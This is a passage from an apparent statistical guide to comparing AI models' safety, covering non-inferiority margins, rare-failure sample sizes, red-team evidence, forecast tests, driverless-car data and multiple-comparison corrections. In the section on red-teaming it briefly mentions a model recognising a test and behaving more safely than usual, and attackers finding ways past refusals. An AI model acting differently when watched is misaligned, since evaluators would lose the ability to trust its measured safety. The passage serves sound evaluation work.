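A developer who chooses the margin after seeing the results can make almost any candidate pass. In the clustered example, the candidate would pass with any margin above 0.7 points. Passing with a margin of 1 point is good evidence only if the developer chose that margin before the test.

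Medicine has a method for justifying margins. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, covers trials that use this design to show that a drug is effective, usually because a superiority trial is not possible. For example, it may be unethical to give patients a placebo when a proven treatment exists. Researchers then use past placebo trials to estimate the old drug's benefit. Suppose it saved 6 lives per 100 patients in those trials, and the lower limit of the confidence interval was 4. A new drug that saved 4 fewer lives than the old one might be no better than a placebo, so the margin has to be below 4. Doctors then decide how much of the benefit patients could reasonably give up, and might settle on a margin of 2 if the new drug had fewer side effects.

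Evidence from past trials sets an upper limit on the margin, and clinical judgement sets the margin within that limit. For AI models, the upper limit helps very little. If a version of the reference model without safety training failed on 40% of the prompts and the reference failed on 6%, the limit would be 34 percentage points. The margin therefore depends almost entirely on how much extra harm is tolerable.

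A fixed margin in percentage points also allows a larger relative increase when the reference model fails less often. One extra point raises a 6% failure rate by a sixth but triples a 0.5% rate. A developer could instead set the margin as a proportion of the reference model's rate, but the test would then need many more prompts when failures are rare.

People who think no deterioration in safety is acceptable may want a margin of zero. This would turn the non-inferiority test into a superiority test, which a candidate exactly as safe as the reference would fail 97.5% of the time. That may be the right rule for a developer who wants every release to be measurably safer. Other developers can better address the concern by testing severe failures separately with a tighter margin, so that fewer insults cannot offset more help with weapons.

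### A difference that was significant but tiny

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, remained as safe when they worked through a scaffold. It used a margin that Gringras had registered publicly before collecting data. Each model was to answer 2,617 questions directly and through three scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold has the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts, has the model answer them separately and combines the results.

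The questions came from tests of social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a model refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112 after exclusions. He set the equivalence margin at 2 points because he judged this to be the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model.

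| Scaffold | Change in share of safe answers | 95% interval | Corrected p-value | Equivalent within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 | 0.017 | yes |
| Multi-agent | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 | 0.017 | yes |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 | below 0.001 | no |

The effects of the first two scaffolds were significant but clearly smaller than the margin. For ReAct, the 90% interval used in the equivalence test ran from −1.19 to −0.30 points. The effect amounts to one additional unsafe answer per 133 questions. Gringras calls this practically negligible, but it would not be if the questions were requests for help with a serious crime.

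A weaker analysis of the same data would have given "no significant difference." When Gringras treated the direct and scaffolded answers as independent, the 95% interval for ReAct widened to between −1.7 and 0.2 points. In the first version of his results, on the *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) project page, the multi-agent effect was not significant (p = 0.066). It met the test for equivalence within 2 points in both versions.

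Results differed much more between the four tests than the average suggests. The multi-agent scaffold lowered the score by 7.6 points on the bias test and raised it by 4.1 on the truthfulness test. Only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and test were equivalent within 2 points. Gringras calls the multi-agent scaffold's overall equivalence misleading in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, his informal account of the first version. Results also differed between models. With the multi-agent scaffold, Llama 4's overall score rose by 3.8 points and GPT-5.2's fell by 3.9. A developer choosing this scaffold for a particular model and purpose would learn little from the average of −0.8.

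Even the large effect of map-reduce may not be a real loss of safety. The scaffold usually removed the multiple-choice options before passing parts of a question to the model, so the model was in effect taking a different test. In a separate experiment, Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. On the three safety tests he included, the open-ended scores were 5 to 20 points higher. He scored the two versions by different methods, so the gap reflects the scoring as well as the question format. But it is much larger than his equivalence margin, so a claim of equivalence in one format may not hold in another.

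### Whether the test could have found a difference

A non-inferiority trial can succeed because a flaw in the trial hides a real difference between the treatments. For example, if patients in both groups often forget to take their pills, the two drugs can appear equally effective even if one is much better. Medical researchers therefore ask whether a trial has assay sensitivity, meaning that it could have detected a difference between an effective treatment and a less effective one.

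The confidence interval does not protect against this problem. Random noise makes the interval wider and non-inferiority harder to show, but other faults shrink the difference itself. An inaccurate judge is one example. If the judge catches a share *s* of real failures and correctly passes a share *t* of good answers, and these shares are the same for both models, then

measured difference = true difference × (*s* + *t* − 1).

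A judge that catches 60% of failures and correctly passes 95% of good answers would make a 2-point rise in the failure rate look like 1.1 points. With a large enough test suite, the candidate could then pass a 1.5-point margin that it should have failed.

An easy test suite can also hide a difference between models. On the open-ended version of Gringras's bias test, the models gave safe answers 99.2% of the time on average, which left little room for them to differ. If both models passed every question, an analyst could mistakenly conclude that they were perfectly equivalent.

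The remedy is to show that the test can detect a known difference. In medicine, this usually means relying on past trials in which the old drug reliably beat a placebo. AI developers can do this more easily, by running an unsafe model on the suite without exposing anyone to it. If the suite cannot distinguish the reference from a model known to be worse, a finding that the candidate is non-inferior means very little.

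Researchers can also check the statistical method before running any model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) simulated its main statistics, first with no effect and then with a planted effect of known size. The aim was for the paired test to produce no more false positives than intended in the first case and to detect the effect in the second. Such simulations can reveal a faulty or underpowered test, but they cannot show whether the questions would reveal unsafe behaviour in a real model.

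Kaplan (2026) combined these precautions in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, a study of methods for running models more cheaply. An AI judge rated answers to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale. Before the run, Kaplan chose 0.3 points as the smallest difference that would matter in practice. He ran the unmodified model twice on each prompt and compared every cheaper version with the average of the two runs.

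The study included two null tests. One compared two runs of the unmodified model and found a difference of −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.08. The other tested a faster way of generating text that, in theory, gives the same distribution of answers as the original model. Any real difference would point to a software error, and the test exposed two such errors during development. The final difference on the main model was 0.05 points, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.16.

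For positive controls, Kaplan used two methods that skip some of the model's layers. Earlier measurements had shown that they lowered quality by 0.59 and 1.05 points. The new test detected both losses in the right order, but they were about twice as large as he had predicted. He attributes the difference to harder problems and a different way of sampling answers. The controls showed that the test could detect a loss, but not that it measured the size of a loss consistently across conditions.

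With these checks in place, a finding of equivalence is more convincing. Storing the model's parameters with 4 bits each instead of 16 left its average rating within the 0.3-point margin. Storing them with 3 bits did not, and the loss was 0.5 points on English prose and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics. The overall result for 4 bits is stronger than the result for any single subject. With 40 prompts in a subject, the 90% interval typically extends about 0.22 points either side of the estimate, so the estimate must be within 0.08 points of zero to show equivalence. These ratings measure the quality of answers, and a model could keep its quality while becoming less safe.

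Kaplan adapted the method to safety in his study of harmful medical advice, calling it a test for "disposition drift". His positive controls were models fine-tuned on known shares of harmful advice. Using the self-interest questions, he could reliably detect a change of about 3 points with reasoning on, but the change had to be between 6.5 and 11 points with reasoning off or on a second model without a reasoning phase.

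This time, Kaplan treated 5 points as "no effect" when planning the experiments, but he says he did not fix that as an equivalence margin before taking the measurements. He therefore reports each null result as the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice was within 3 points of the model trained only on correct advice. Readers may accept that as equivalence if they can tolerate a difference of 5 points, but not if they can tolerate only 1.

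That bound doesn't account for differences of up to about 3 points between rented servers. It also holds only with reasoning on, since the gap was 30 points with reasoning off. In some other comparisons, including those of the second model's fine-tunes on correct advice, the test could not rule out a change of 5 points. Kaplan says those results mean only that the test detected no change.

### When every release is slightly worse

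If a developer uses non-inferiority tests to compare each model with the one before it, every model can pass even though small declines add up to a large one over several releases. Medical researchers call the equivalent problem with drugs "biocreep".

Suppose a company's first model fails on 4% of safety prompts, and each new release has a true failure rate half a point higher than the last. The company tests every release against its predecessor on 40,000 independent prompts, with a margin of 1 point. If the two models disagree on about 5% of prompts, the standard error is about 0.11 points and each release has a 99% chance of passing. After eight releases, the failure rate has doubled to 8%, yet all eight releases have probably passed. Testing on more prompts would make a release that is half a point worse even more likely to pass.

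The standard solution is to compare every release with the first model. If the company did this, the first release would still pass. The second would be a full point worse than the first model, exactly at the margin, and would have only a 2.5% chance of passing. The third would almost certainly fail. The margin would then limit the total decline instead of the decline at each step.

Kaplan's drift study compared every model with a fixed reference, the version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the model trained on 90% harmful advice scored 36 points below that reference on self-interest, but less than 6 points below the model trained on 75% harmful advice. A developer who made only the second comparison would have missed most of the change.

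A fixed reference has problems of its own. The old model may no longer be available to run, and comparing new results with its stored scores would mix real changes with changes in the judge or software. The test prompts may have leaked into the training data of newer models. The old model may also become too easy to match: if attackers have found new ways past its refusals, a new model could be no worse than this three-year-old one on prompts that include those attacks and still perform poorly.

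The company could therefore replace the reference only with a model shown to be superior to it, so that the standard can rise but is unlikely to fall. It should then retest the new reference alongside each later candidate, because the reference's earlier score may have been partly luck. The choice of reference also matters outside the company, because under some official rules new models are judged against a reference model.

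## Comparing models whose failures are rare

The most serious failures, such as usable help with a biological weapon, are often the rarest. Suppose a reference model gives such help on one prompt in 1,000 and a candidate on one in 2,000. The candidate would halve the harm, but on a suite of 500 prompts there is a 47% chance that neither model fails. Every loss differential is then zero, and a paired test gives no result.

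Zero failures do not imply a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of passing *n* independent prompts is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model fails on none of 500 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.6%, or one failure in 167 prompts. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The bound is higher when prompts are related. If the 500 prompts are 100 scenarios with five paraphrases each, and the model always passes or fails all five together, the bound rises to about 3%.

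### Counting failures instead of prompts

In an exact McNemar test, five discordant pairs (prompts that only one of the two models fails) that all favour the candidate give a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, and six give 0.031. With fewer than six discordant pairs, no result can be significant at the 5% level, however many prompts both models passed.

Even if the candidate model never fails, the test can't show that it makes fewer errors until the reference model has failed at least six times. If the reference model fails on 0.1% of prompts, a suite of 500 prompts would produce at least six failures in about one test in 70,000. An 80% chance of at least six failures requires about 7,900 prompts.

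If the two models' failures are unrelated, the usual power formula gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference when one model fails half as often as the other.

| Failure rates | Prompts for each model | Expected failures, both models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 65 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 | 70 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 71 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 471,000 | 71 |

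When failures are rare, a failure rate estimated from *k* failures has a standard error of about 1/√*k* of the rate. That is 20% for 25 failures and 50% for four, whether they came from 1,000 prompts or a million. If failures are a thousand times rarer, estimating their rate with the same relative precision therefore takes about a thousand times as many prompts.

Pairing reduces the number of prompts needed if the models fail on the same prompts. If the candidate failed only on prompts where the reference also failed, the number needed to separate failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would fall from about 47,000 to 16,000, which is still far more than most safety suites contain.

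### What a clean red-team result is worth

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour. Developers often report that a red-team test found none, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change anyone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that a model's failure rate is *p* and that it is only half of *p*. A clean result is more probable under the lower rate, by a factor of

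[(1 − *p*/2)/(1 − *p*)]<sup>*n*</sup>.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If *p* is 0.1%, a clean result on AdvBench is only 1.3 times as probable under the lower rate as under the higher one. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand would then give the lower one a probability of 56%.

Turning the formula round gives the number of prompts that a model must pass before the evidence reaches a chosen strength.

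| Factor in favour of the lower rate | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur derives the required factor from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. A regulator who considers both rates equally likely and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a factor of 100. Existing suites are large enough to give useful evidence about failures that occur on 1% of prompts, but far too small for much rarer ones. If nobody can afford more than 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot reach a factor of 2 when *p* is below about one in 72,000. Using half of *p* as the acceptable rate matters little here, because comparing *p* with zero would only halve the numbers in the table.

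Comparing two models takes more prompts than checking one. Kaur estimates the power of eight published suites to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The power ranges from 15% for the smallest suite, with 250 prompts, to 59% for the largest, with 2,100. One of the eight measures excessive refusals and another tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so these figures reflect the suites' sizes and don't measure their quality.

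Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than an observed failure. With 520 prompts, this is true when *p* is above 0.13%. But above 0.27%, a single failure also favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would probably have produced more failures. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only when *p* is between those two values. Besides, a reproducible failure proves that the model is capable of the behaviour, which no number of clean prompts can rule out.

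These calculations need a clear count of independent trials, which developers do not always publish. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that produce a harmful response runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the failure rate per answer, which matters more to users.

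### Why a quiet period favours the less cautious forecast

Forecasters of extreme events also have few informative cases, and the Diebold–Mariano test can then mislead them in a predictable direction. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, explains why using a common score for forecasts that give a range, where lower scores are better. If the range should contain the outcome 99% of the time, the score is the width of the range plus 200 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it.

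Suppose one forecaster predicts that tomorrow's electricity price will be between 40 and 60, and a more cautious one predicts between 35 and 65. Each forecaster's score is the width of the range plus 200 times the distance by which the price falls outside it, and lower scores are better. At any price from 40 to 60, they score 20 and 30, so the first forecaster leads by 10, which anyone could have calculated in advance. At a price of 70, the first scores 20 + 200 × 10 = 2,020 and the second scores 30 + 200 × 5 = 1,030. This difference of 990 cancels the lead the first forecaster would build over 99 days with prices between 40 and 60.

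An outcome beyond a forecast limit is an exceedance, and only exceedances provide new information about which forecaster is better. Coelho proves that for some pairs of forecasts, no test can avoid waiting for them. He constructs two situations that differ only in how often exceedances occur. The forecasts are equally good in one situation and unequal in the other. A test that errs with a probability of at most δ in each situation needs at least

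(1 − τ)(*H*/Δ)² ln(1/(4δ))

expected exceedances. Here τ is the probability that the outcome exceeds a correct forecast limit, *H* is the distance between the two limits, and Δ is the difference in average score to be detected. If Δ is half of *H* and δ is 5%, the minimum is about six exceedances. That takes about 640 observations when τ is 1% and 6,400 when it is 0.1%.

With fewer exceedances, the Diebold–Mariano test often still gives a result. If there are none, the less cautious forecaster scores better every day by nearly the same amount, so the standard error is tiny and the difference looks highly significant. The probability of a false result in that forecaster's favour is at least roughly the probability of a period without exceedances.

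The distortion persists after the first exceedance. Coelho simulated samples of 250 observations with two forecasters whose 99% ranges were equally good on average, so the test should have favoured each forecaster 2.5% of the time. It favoured the narrower ranges in 12.0% of samples when outcomes were normally distributed and in 18.6% when extreme outcomes were more common. It favoured the wider ranges in at most 0.3%. In every simulation with fewer than 25 expected exceedances, the test favoured the narrower ranges more than twice as often as it should have.

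The small-sample correction of Harvey and colleagues and the fixed-smoothing method of Coroneo and Iacone changed these rates by at most 1.5 percentage points. Both methods correct the variance estimate, but the problem is that many small leads for one forecaster hide a few large ones for the other. Coelho got better results by resampling the data to estimate how the test statistic varies. This "bootstrap-t" test kept the error rate at or below 3.6% in all but the smallest sample, where it was 6.4%.

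Coelho found the same pattern in the daily returns of seven stock indices from 2000 to 2026. Six models forecast the loss that would be exceeded on only 2.5% of days, and the average loss on those days. In the median 250-day window, losses exceeded at least one of the two forecasts being compared on nine days. He checked each significant result against the models' ranking on all the other days. That ranking contradicted 18.4% of the results that favoured the less conservative model, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more conservative one.

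The windows for different indices overlap in time, so the tests provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests would. Coelho's 95% interval for the gap between those two percentages runs from 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points. For losses expected on 1% of days, the percentages are 21.1% and 10.5%, but the 95% interval for the gap starts at zero.

Coelho's paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher. He has published his code, and an earlier study supports the main finding. In *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, Bauer (2025) simulated market data and found that the test had little power to detect models that underestimated the most extreme risks, although it improved with longer samples. With up to two years of data, it sometimes significantly favoured the wrong model. Bauer concludes that reliable comparisons of forecasts of extreme risk need several years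 of data, by which time the market may have changed.

### When usefulness hides harm

When safety is scored pass or fail, a prompt that neither model fails gives a loss differential of zero and favours neither model. If the score instead subtracts harm from usefulness, a more permissive model gains a little on every such prompt. Neither Coelho nor Bauer studies language models, but it is reasonable to infer that their finding applies to the second kind of score.

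Suppose a permissive candidate is more useful than the reference by 0.02 points per prompt, but once in every 2,000 prompts it does harm that the reference would have avoided, which lowers its score by 50 points. The extra harm lowers the average by 50/2,000 = 0.025 points per prompt, so the candidate is worse overall by 0.005 points per prompt.

A developer who tests both models on 500 prompts has a (1 − 1/2,000)<sup>500</sup> = 78% chance of seeing no extra harm. In that case, the candidate scores about 0.02 points higher. If the gain in usefulness has a standard deviation of 0.1 from prompt to prompt, this lead is 4.5 standard errors from zero, so the worse model appears clearly better.

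Even when the candidate causes an extra harm, the test is unlikely to show that it is worse. With one extra harm in 500 prompts, the average differential falls to −0.08, but the standard error rises to 0.10, so the result is not significant. The candidate would need five extra harms to be significantly worse, which happens about once in 150,000 runs. Detecting its true disadvantage with 80% power would take about 390,000 prompts and nearly 200 extra harms.

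Reporting harm separately shows how uncertain its rate is. After 500 prompts without an extra harm, the upper 95% bound on the rate of extra harms is 0.6%. With a penalty of 50 points each, extra harms could lower the score by up to 0.3 points per prompt, 15 times the gain in usefulness. The developer would need about 7,500 prompts without an extra harm before the upper bound on this loss fell below the gain. Changing the penalty from 50 points to 5 would reduce this to about 750 prompts, so the developer should set the penalty before seeing the results.

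### Driverless cars and human drivers

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to measure rare failures. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 3/(1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a single death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the RAND report, explains that this would show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than the human one.

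Estimating the death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires observing about 96 deaths, since 1.96/√96 is 0.2. At the rate for human drivers, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 400 years to cover that distance. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineering mailing list, accepted the calculation but asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, the time falls to 14 years. But a company can put that many cars on the road only after deciding they are safe enough.

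Crashes are far more common than deaths, and researchers can already compare crash rates. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, drove without anyone behind the wheel. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a preprint that reviews this research, the study divided crashes into 11 groups and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier comparison by Kusano and colleagues, over 7.1 million miles, found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with injuries.

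A study from outside the company, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found a lower crash rate. Over about 50 million driverless miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) counted 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Human drivers in the same places would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The human benchmark covers 222 billion miles, so almost all the random error comes from Waymo's 64 crashes. If those crashes were independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 59% to 75%.

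Most of the remaining uncertainty is about what counts as a crash. Companies must report far smaller incidents than drivers usually do, so the IIHS researchers read the reports and kept only 22% of the 736 crashes that all companies had reported in their data. The result depends on their judgement, but even if they had missed as many Waymo crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would still have been 36% below the human rate. The comparison is also limited because the cars did not use freeways and often drove empty, so there were fewer people to injure (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

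The same 50 million miles contain almost no information about deaths. At the rate in the RAND report, human drivers would have caused about 0.5 deaths over that distance. Cars that were just as deadly would have had a 58% chance of causing none.

Waymo's own later figures fall between these two cases. The trade site EVwire reports that over more than 220 million miles, the cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, or 45 fewer. That implies about 3 crashes instead of an expected 48. Even with so few crashes, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 82% to 99%, because the expected number is much larger and is estimated precisely. For deaths, even 220 million miles with no deaths would fall short of the 275 million that the rule of three requires.

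AI developers can also benefit from knowing a reference model's failure rate precisely. If long experience has established that the reference model fails on exactly 0.1% of prompts, showing that a candidate fails on 0.05% takes about 26,000 new prompts for the candidate alone, instead of 47,000 for each model. This assumes that the prompts and the judge have not changed since the reference rate was established.

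### Ways of getting more information

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not settle the question. They suggested alternatives including accelerated tests, simulation and prepared scenarios, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. Each produces more information per mile, or per prompt, by adding an assumption.

Harsher test conditions make failures more frequent. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is a determined attack, that the reference model fails on 5% of attacks and the candidate on 2.5%, and that neither fails on other requests. Telling the models apart would take about 940,000 prompts if they were sampled at random from all requests, but about 900 if all of them were attacks. The attack-only comparison is valid if the attacks in the suite resemble real ones and ordinary requests cause no failures. To calculate how often each model fails in use, the developer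 must also know how common attacks are.

A demanding test can expose a poor system quickly. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track. The system crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. A few thousand miles are enough to reject a system that bad, but not to show that a good one is safer than a person.

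Skilled attackers can also provide more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's example, a red-team campaign breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely if the model is acceptable. If *p* is 0.1%, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence. But if the same attackers could also break acceptable models 90% of the time, a failed campaign would not help distinguish acceptable models from unsafe ones.

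Kaur therefore recommends trying the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Even then, the target may recognise the test and behave more safely than usual, which would make the result too favourable. Also, 100 attempts that each build on the last count as only one trial.

Comparing models only on cases where something went wrong favors models that overstate risk. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) compared an ideal forecaster with one who always added 2.5 to the ideal forecast, in a simulation where most outcomes lay between −2 and 2. Over all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecaster and 6.96 for the other. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, it was 2.12 for the ideal forecaster and 1.61 for the other, so the worse forecaster appeared better. A safety team avoids this mistake if it selects severe prompts before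 seeing the answers.

Precursor events, such as near misses in traffic or partly harmful answers from a model, are more common than disasters. Comparing models by their precursors assumes that the model with fewer precursors also has fewer disasters, which is plausible but can be false. For example, a model could learn to avoid offensive language without becoming less likely to help with a weapon. Even when the model with fewer precursors does have fewer disasters, the difference in precursors may be larger or smaller than the difference in disasters. In the IIHS study, Waymo's advantage was 68% for all crashes and 81% for crashes with injuries.

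Another option is to fit a curve to moderate failures and extend it to estimate how often severe ones occur. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers score above 5 on a harm scale with no upper limit, and 0.1% score above 7. If the share falls tenfold with every 2 points, one answer in 316,000 scores above 12. If the share instead falls as a power of the score, one in 40,000 does. Both curves match the two observed shares exactly, but their estimates for scores above 12, where there are no data, differ by a factor of eight.

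Coelho proves that comparing forecasts of average extreme losses requires some assumption of this kind. If losses have no known limit, no test with a controlled error rate can reliably show that the less conservative forecast is better, because a huge loss too improbable to appear in the sample could always reverse the ranking. The same argument should apply to a permissive AI model if the harm it might do has no upper limit.

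A confidence sequence is a series of confidence intervals, one after each observation, with a stated probability that they all contain the true value. The guarantee therefore holds even if a developer checks the results repeatedly. Coelho's version also allows for the largest loss that could have occurred on each occasion, so a period without large losses does not make the intervals misleadingly narrow. He compared it with the standard Diebold–Mariano test on seven data sets with 99% forecast ranges. The Diebold–Mariano test found a difference in 54% of the pairs of methods, compared with 18% for the confidence sequence.

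The confidence sequence's findings were more reliable. When Coelho used only the first half of each data set, the second half supported all 15 of the confidence sequence's significant results and about 90% of the standard test's 49. In his simulations, however, the confidence sequence needed two to three times as many observations to reach the same power. It also assumes that the analyst can put a limit on each loss in advance, which for AI models means stating the worst harm a single answer could do.

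Developers can also combine test results with earlier evidence. Another contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argued that Kalra and Paddock ignored everything known about a car except its mileage, even though nobody would build one without extensive precautions. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that their cars cause deaths at a tenth of the human rate, and think the only other possibility is twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be 98.6% sure of the lower rate. Engineers who started at 50% would reach only 89% with the same record, so the design evidence behind the starting figure needs as much scrutiny as the mileage.

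## Many models, many suites and repeated testing

A significance test limits the chance of a false alarm in a single comparison that the developer chose beforehand, but developers usually make several. If two equally safe models take twelve independent suites, the chance that at least one suite shows a significant difference is

1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup> = 46%.

The chance of at least one significant result in the candidate's favour is 26%. If a developer reports only the suite that gave such a result, the p-value would be correct for that suite on its own. It is misleading because the developer would have reported a different suite if the candidate had come out ahead there instead.

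A hospital that cares only about medical prompts, and chose the medical suite in advance, can use that suite's p-value without correction, regardless of the results on the other eleven suites. Whether a p-value needs correcting depends on how many results could have been reported as the main finding.

### Corrections for several tests

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the 5% cut-off by the number of tests. With twelve suites, a p-value has to be below 0.0042. Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni's. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the *k*-th smallest p-value with *k* × 0.05/12. It takes the largest *k* that passes and counts the *k* smallest p-values as significant.

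Suppose the six smallest p-values from twelve suites are 0.001, 0.0044, 0.008, 0.014, 0.030 and 0.045, and the other six are all above 0.10.

| Method | Cut-offs, from the smallest p-value up | Significant suites |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 throughout | 6 |
| Bonferroni | 0.0042 throughout | 1 |
| Holm | 0.0042, 0.0045, 0.0050, … | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 0.0042, 0.0083, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.0208, … | 4 |

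Holm's method keeps the probability of making even one false claim at or below 5%, however the tests are related. Benjamini and Hochberg's method keeps the expected share of false claims among all the claims made at or below 5%, provided that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. A developer who will advertise each improvement separately should use Holm's method. A team that screens a hundred behaviours to decide which to study further can tolerate a few false leads, and Benjamini and Hochberg's method finds more of the real differences.

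The 500-prompt comparison had a p-value of 0.049. If that were the smallest of twelve p-values, Holm's method would raise it to 12 × 0.049 = 0.59.

A correction also makes deterioration harder to detect. Suppose the candidate has become worse on one suite by an amount that an uncorrected test would detect 80% of the time. With the Bonferroni cut-off for twelve suites, the chance of detecting it falls to 47%. A safety team looking for deterioration may therefore prefer to treat every uncorrected p-value below 0.05 as a warning and retest those suites with new prompts.

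Ranking *m* models involves *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, or 36 for nine models. In *evalci*'s reanalysis of nine models' published accuracy on MMLU, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 comparisons. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) fits a single statistical model to the scores of six language models on 1,497 shared questions. For two language models, the method reduces to Miller's paired and clustered formulas. Mandujano Reyes concludes that claims about the ranking are justified only if the analysis pairs the models' scores by question and corrects for the number of comparisons.

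### The best of many candidates

Developers often train many versions of a model and compare the best one with the reference. Suppose the best of ten candidates leads the reference by 2 points on the 500 prompts, with a standard error of 1.02. If this were the only comparison, the one-sided p-value would be 0.024. Bonferroni's correction raises it to 0.24, which is too high because the ten comparisons share the same prompts and the same reference. If the reference happened to make more errors than usual on those prompts, every candidate looks better.

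The econometrician Halbert White published a test for this situation in 2000, called the reality check. Its null hypothesis is that no candidate is better than the reference. The analyst

1. calculates each candidate's average loss differential and notes the largest,
2. resamples the prompts with replacement, keeping all the models' results on a prompt together,
3. subtracts each candidate's original average from its resampled one, which imposes the assumption that no candidate differs from the reference,
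4. records the largest of these centred averages, and
5. repeats this thousands of times.

The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest centred average exceeds the observed lead. If the ten candidates' differentials have equal variances and pairwise correlations of 0.5, the p-value in the example is about 0.14. That is lower than Bonferroni's 0.24, but still far from significant.

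Adding one bad candidate can make the reality check miss a real improvement. Suppose the reference fails on 6% of prompts, a good candidate on 3% and an erratic one on 20%. The good candidate's lead of 3 points has a standard error of 1 point, so it is clearly real. The erratic candidate disagrees with the reference on 24% of prompts, so the difference between their failure rates has a standard error of 2.1 points. The reality check treats the erratic candidate as if it were equal to the reference, in which case it would lead by more than 3.5 points by chance in 5% of repetitions. The good candidate's 3-point lead is below that threshold, so it is not significant.

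Peter Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability makes two changes. It divides each average by its standard error, so a noisy candidate no longer dominates the maximum. It also leaves a candidate's poor average unchanged if the candidate trails the reference by more than √(2 ln ln *n*) standard errors, which is 1.91 for 500 prompts. The erratic candidate trails by almost seven standard errors, so it hardly affects the result, and the good candidate's lead is significant.

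Bauer points out that a rejection by either test shows only that at least one candidate beats the reference. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf's stepwise method, also from 2005, identifies which candidates do. Much like Holm's method, it removes the candidates that pass and repeats the test on the rest with a lower cut-off, but it still allows for the correlations.

### A confidence set of leading models

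All of these methods need a reference model, which a buyer choosing among several companies' models may not have. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) proposes a procedure that starts with all the models and repeatedly removes the worst until the remaining ones could plausibly be equally good. The remaining set contains the best model with a chosen level of confidence, much as a confidence interval contains an unknown number.

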